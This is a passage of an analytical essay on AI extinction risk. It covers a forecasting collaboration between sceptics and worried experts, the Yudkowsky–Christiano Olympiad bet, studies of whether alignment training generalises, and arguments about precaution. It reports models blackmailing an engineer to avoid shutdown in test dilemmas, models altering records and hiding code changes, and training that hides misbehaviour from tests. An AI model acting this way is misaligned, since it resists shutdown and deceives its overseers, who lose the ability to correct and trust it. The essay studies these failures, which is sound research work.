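The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had taken part in the tournament. The organisers found the 11 worried participants, all experts, through the effective altruism movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, both groups read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

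Sceptical and worried participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the median worried participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously, rather than because of anything the sceptics said.

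The group came up with about 250 ideas for events before 2030 that might change their minds, and made forecasts about the most promising ones. These were among the best:

| Event by 2030 | Chance (worried / sceptics) | Risk of catastrophe if it happens (worried / sceptics) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
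| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% |

The first question did the most to bring the two sides together, but for the median pair of opponents, its answer should narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* invites readers to find better questions.

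Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Expected rises and falls in probability have to balance, so a person who gives a catastrophe a 0.1 per cent chance can expect at most a 10 per cent chance of later going above 1 per cent, and at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 20 per cent. The sceptics could still change their minds a good deal if something surprising happened. A finding that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, which they didn't expect, would multiply the median sceptic's odds by about ten.

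The project is some evidence against the charge that worried people are immune to evidence, since its worried participants named several events that would greatly reduce their worry. But the two events that would reassure them most both depend on the opinions of alignment researchers or of experts chosen by their own side. Similarly, the sceptics' most informative question was whether other superforecasters would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants would take such a change as a sign that their peers had seen important new evidence. That is sensible, but it leaves open what evidence should persuade the peers. The worried participants also weren't defending the book's thesis, since even the most worried of them began at 65 per cent.

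The worried and sceptical groups disagreed less about the distant future. The median participant in each gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group put the chance of a range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30. But the worried group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics also stressed how many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die, while one worried participant wrote that "Non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The two arguments can't both be decisive, and listing the steps doesn't show which is stronger.

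The exact figures don't mean much because there were only 22 participants, all hand-picked. They spent about ten minutes on most of the questions, and nobody asked how their views would change if several of the events happened together, which could shift those views much more than any single event.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky has made at least one forecast that anyone could check. In November 2021 he and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected smoother progress in AI, debated whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts. Christiano wrote "Maybe I'll go 8%". Yudkowsky said "at least 16%", then clarified that he meant the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. He never gave a higher figure, so Christiano treated the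 forecast as 16 per cent.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model had the same time limits as human contestants and no tools or internet access. One reader of Christiano's post thought this didn't yet meet the strict terms. Another later reported that a prediction market on the question had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed it.

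The likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favour is 0.16/0.08 = 2. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to have the better picture of AI would now give Yudkowsky a 67 per cent chance. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84 ≈ 1.1 in Christiano's favour, and the same person would have given Christiano only a 52 per cent chance.

Even 67 per cent is probably too high. Neither man had studied the question for long, and one reader suggested multiplying the odds by 1.05 instead of 2. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to change one's mind only a little. He had also given an AI a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem, and that forecast held up, because OpenAI's model solved five of the six problems and missed the last.

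The forecast was about the speed of progress, not danger. Christiano had said in advance that an early gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid leap in ability, from 30 to 50 per cent. A sudden leap would make it harder to fix problems along the way, so the result gives a little indirect support to the claim that developers get only one try. It isn't evidence about what an AI would want. Participants in the adversarial collaboration also treated progress in mathematics as weak evidence about danger. If AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the median worried participant would be slightly less worried than otherwise.

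Another reader of Christiano's post had given 30 per cent, which beats Yudkowsky's forecast by a ratio of 1.9, nearly the margin by which Yudkowsky beat Christiano. Someone who expected AI to improve quickly and cause no trouble could have made the same forecast. Christiano works on making AI safe, so the contest between him and Yudkowsky was between two people who both saw a danger.

The two men looked for other disagreements but found it hard to agree on any that would be settled in time. Yudkowsky named some outcomes that would fit Christiano's view better than his own, including the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. If that happened and people carried on living with the AIs responsible, it would count against Yudkowsky's expectations. Christiano said, "I don't think worldviews usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined".

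### Whether alignment training carries over

Alignment research bears more directly on the first of the four claims, that developers can't choose what an AI ends up wanting. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Anthropic's older models from misbehaving in made-up dilemmas. In one of these, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and compared how often it misbehaved:

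| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A much smaller set of conversations in which it advises people on *their* dilemmas | About 1% |

The last method worked even though giving advice is quite unlike the tests, in which the AI had to act for itself. Its success depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate was 19 per cent. In another experiment, training on documents about those values, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

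Training directly on dilemmas like the tests was less useful than the scores suggested, because it didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than some later models. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much. In Mayo's terms, the test is no longer severe, since the model would probably pass even if the underlying problem remained.

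Barnett and colleagues can point out that developers noticed a problem, tried several remedies and found one that worked in situations it wasn't designed for. But their claim that "You do get what you train for" fits poorly with the fact that thousands of examples of the right behaviour barely changed what the model did. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that the link between training and behaviour was as hard to predict as they claimed, since what worked surprised the researchers, but they can't easily say that training never affects behaviour beyond the cases it covers.

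Later work is just as mixed. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) adds that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. If so, researchers who read a model's written reasoning will miss more, and good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety.

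In other simulated settings, researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog found models altering records and hiding changes to code. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working alone, found ways to improve other models' scores on benchmarks for ten kinds of failure without making them less capable. This result is encouraging for anyone who relies on trial and error, provided the fixes also work outside the benchmarks.

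Suppose the probability that a fix carries over is 0.8 if trial and error will be enough and 0.5 if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, while the probability of finding new failures elsewhere is 0.5 if trial and error will be enough and 0.8 if they are right. Together, the two results then favour neither side. These figures are invented, but anyone who thinks the recent findings clearly favour one side should be able to say which figures to change.

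These experiments also can't settle whether methods that work on today's AIs will work on one that could defeat us. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned", but writing as evhub in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he says he is still very worried about future ones. The two sides could make this easier to test by predicting, before each new generation of models, how much of a fix's benefit will remain in more capable systems and unfamiliar situations. If the share fell steadily as models became more capable, that would count against Barnett and colleagues' view. If it stayed high, Yudkowsky and Soares would have less reason to expect a sudden failure later.

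### Acting before anyone can test the claim

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI before anyone knows who is right. Advocates of precaution argue that if developers get only one try, waiting for proof of the danger means running the risk. A claim that nobody can test in time may still be probable enough to act on, just as a town may have good reason to build a sea wall before it knows whether a flood will come.

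How much this justifies depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and some measure would reduce its probability by a tenth. With the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent, the expected benefit is

8 billion × 0.0012 × 0.1 = 960,000 lives

With the worried group's 20 per cent, the expected number of lives saved is 160 million. If the measure delayed new medicines and so caused 100,000 deaths, both groups should support it. If it caused 5 million, only the worried group should. Several sceptics seemed to accept the first point. One told Rosenberg and colleagues that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing most of humanity was 1 per cent or 25. That is right for measures with small drawbacks but not for those with large ones, such as the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky and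 Soares want.

One objection to this argument for precaution is that anyone can invent a catastrophe, give it a probability of 0.12 per cent and multiply by 8 billion people. Someone could claim, for instance, that halting AI would leave us unable to stop a terrible pandemic. If that claim is equally probable and just as hard to test, it cancels out the argument for halting AI. Untestability alone is therefore not a reason for precaution, and supporters still need arguments that their catastrophe is more likely than the ones their remedy might cause. Narayanan and Kapoor add that restricting AI to a few companies or governments would concentrate power and create new dangers. They prefer measures that make society more resilient, which would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

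Precautions that also produce information are easier to defend. Independent evaluations of dangerous abilities cost little compared with a halt, and both groups in the adversarial collaboration said that the results could change their views. Developers could say in advance which results would make them stop and which would let them continue, and keep some tests out of training so that a pass remains informative. But this only works if dangerous AIs show signs of trouble while people can still control them. Barnett and colleagues expect that they will. Someone who gives Yudkowsky and Soares even a 10 per cent chance of being right that humanity gets only one try has a reason to take some precautions before an AI fails any test.
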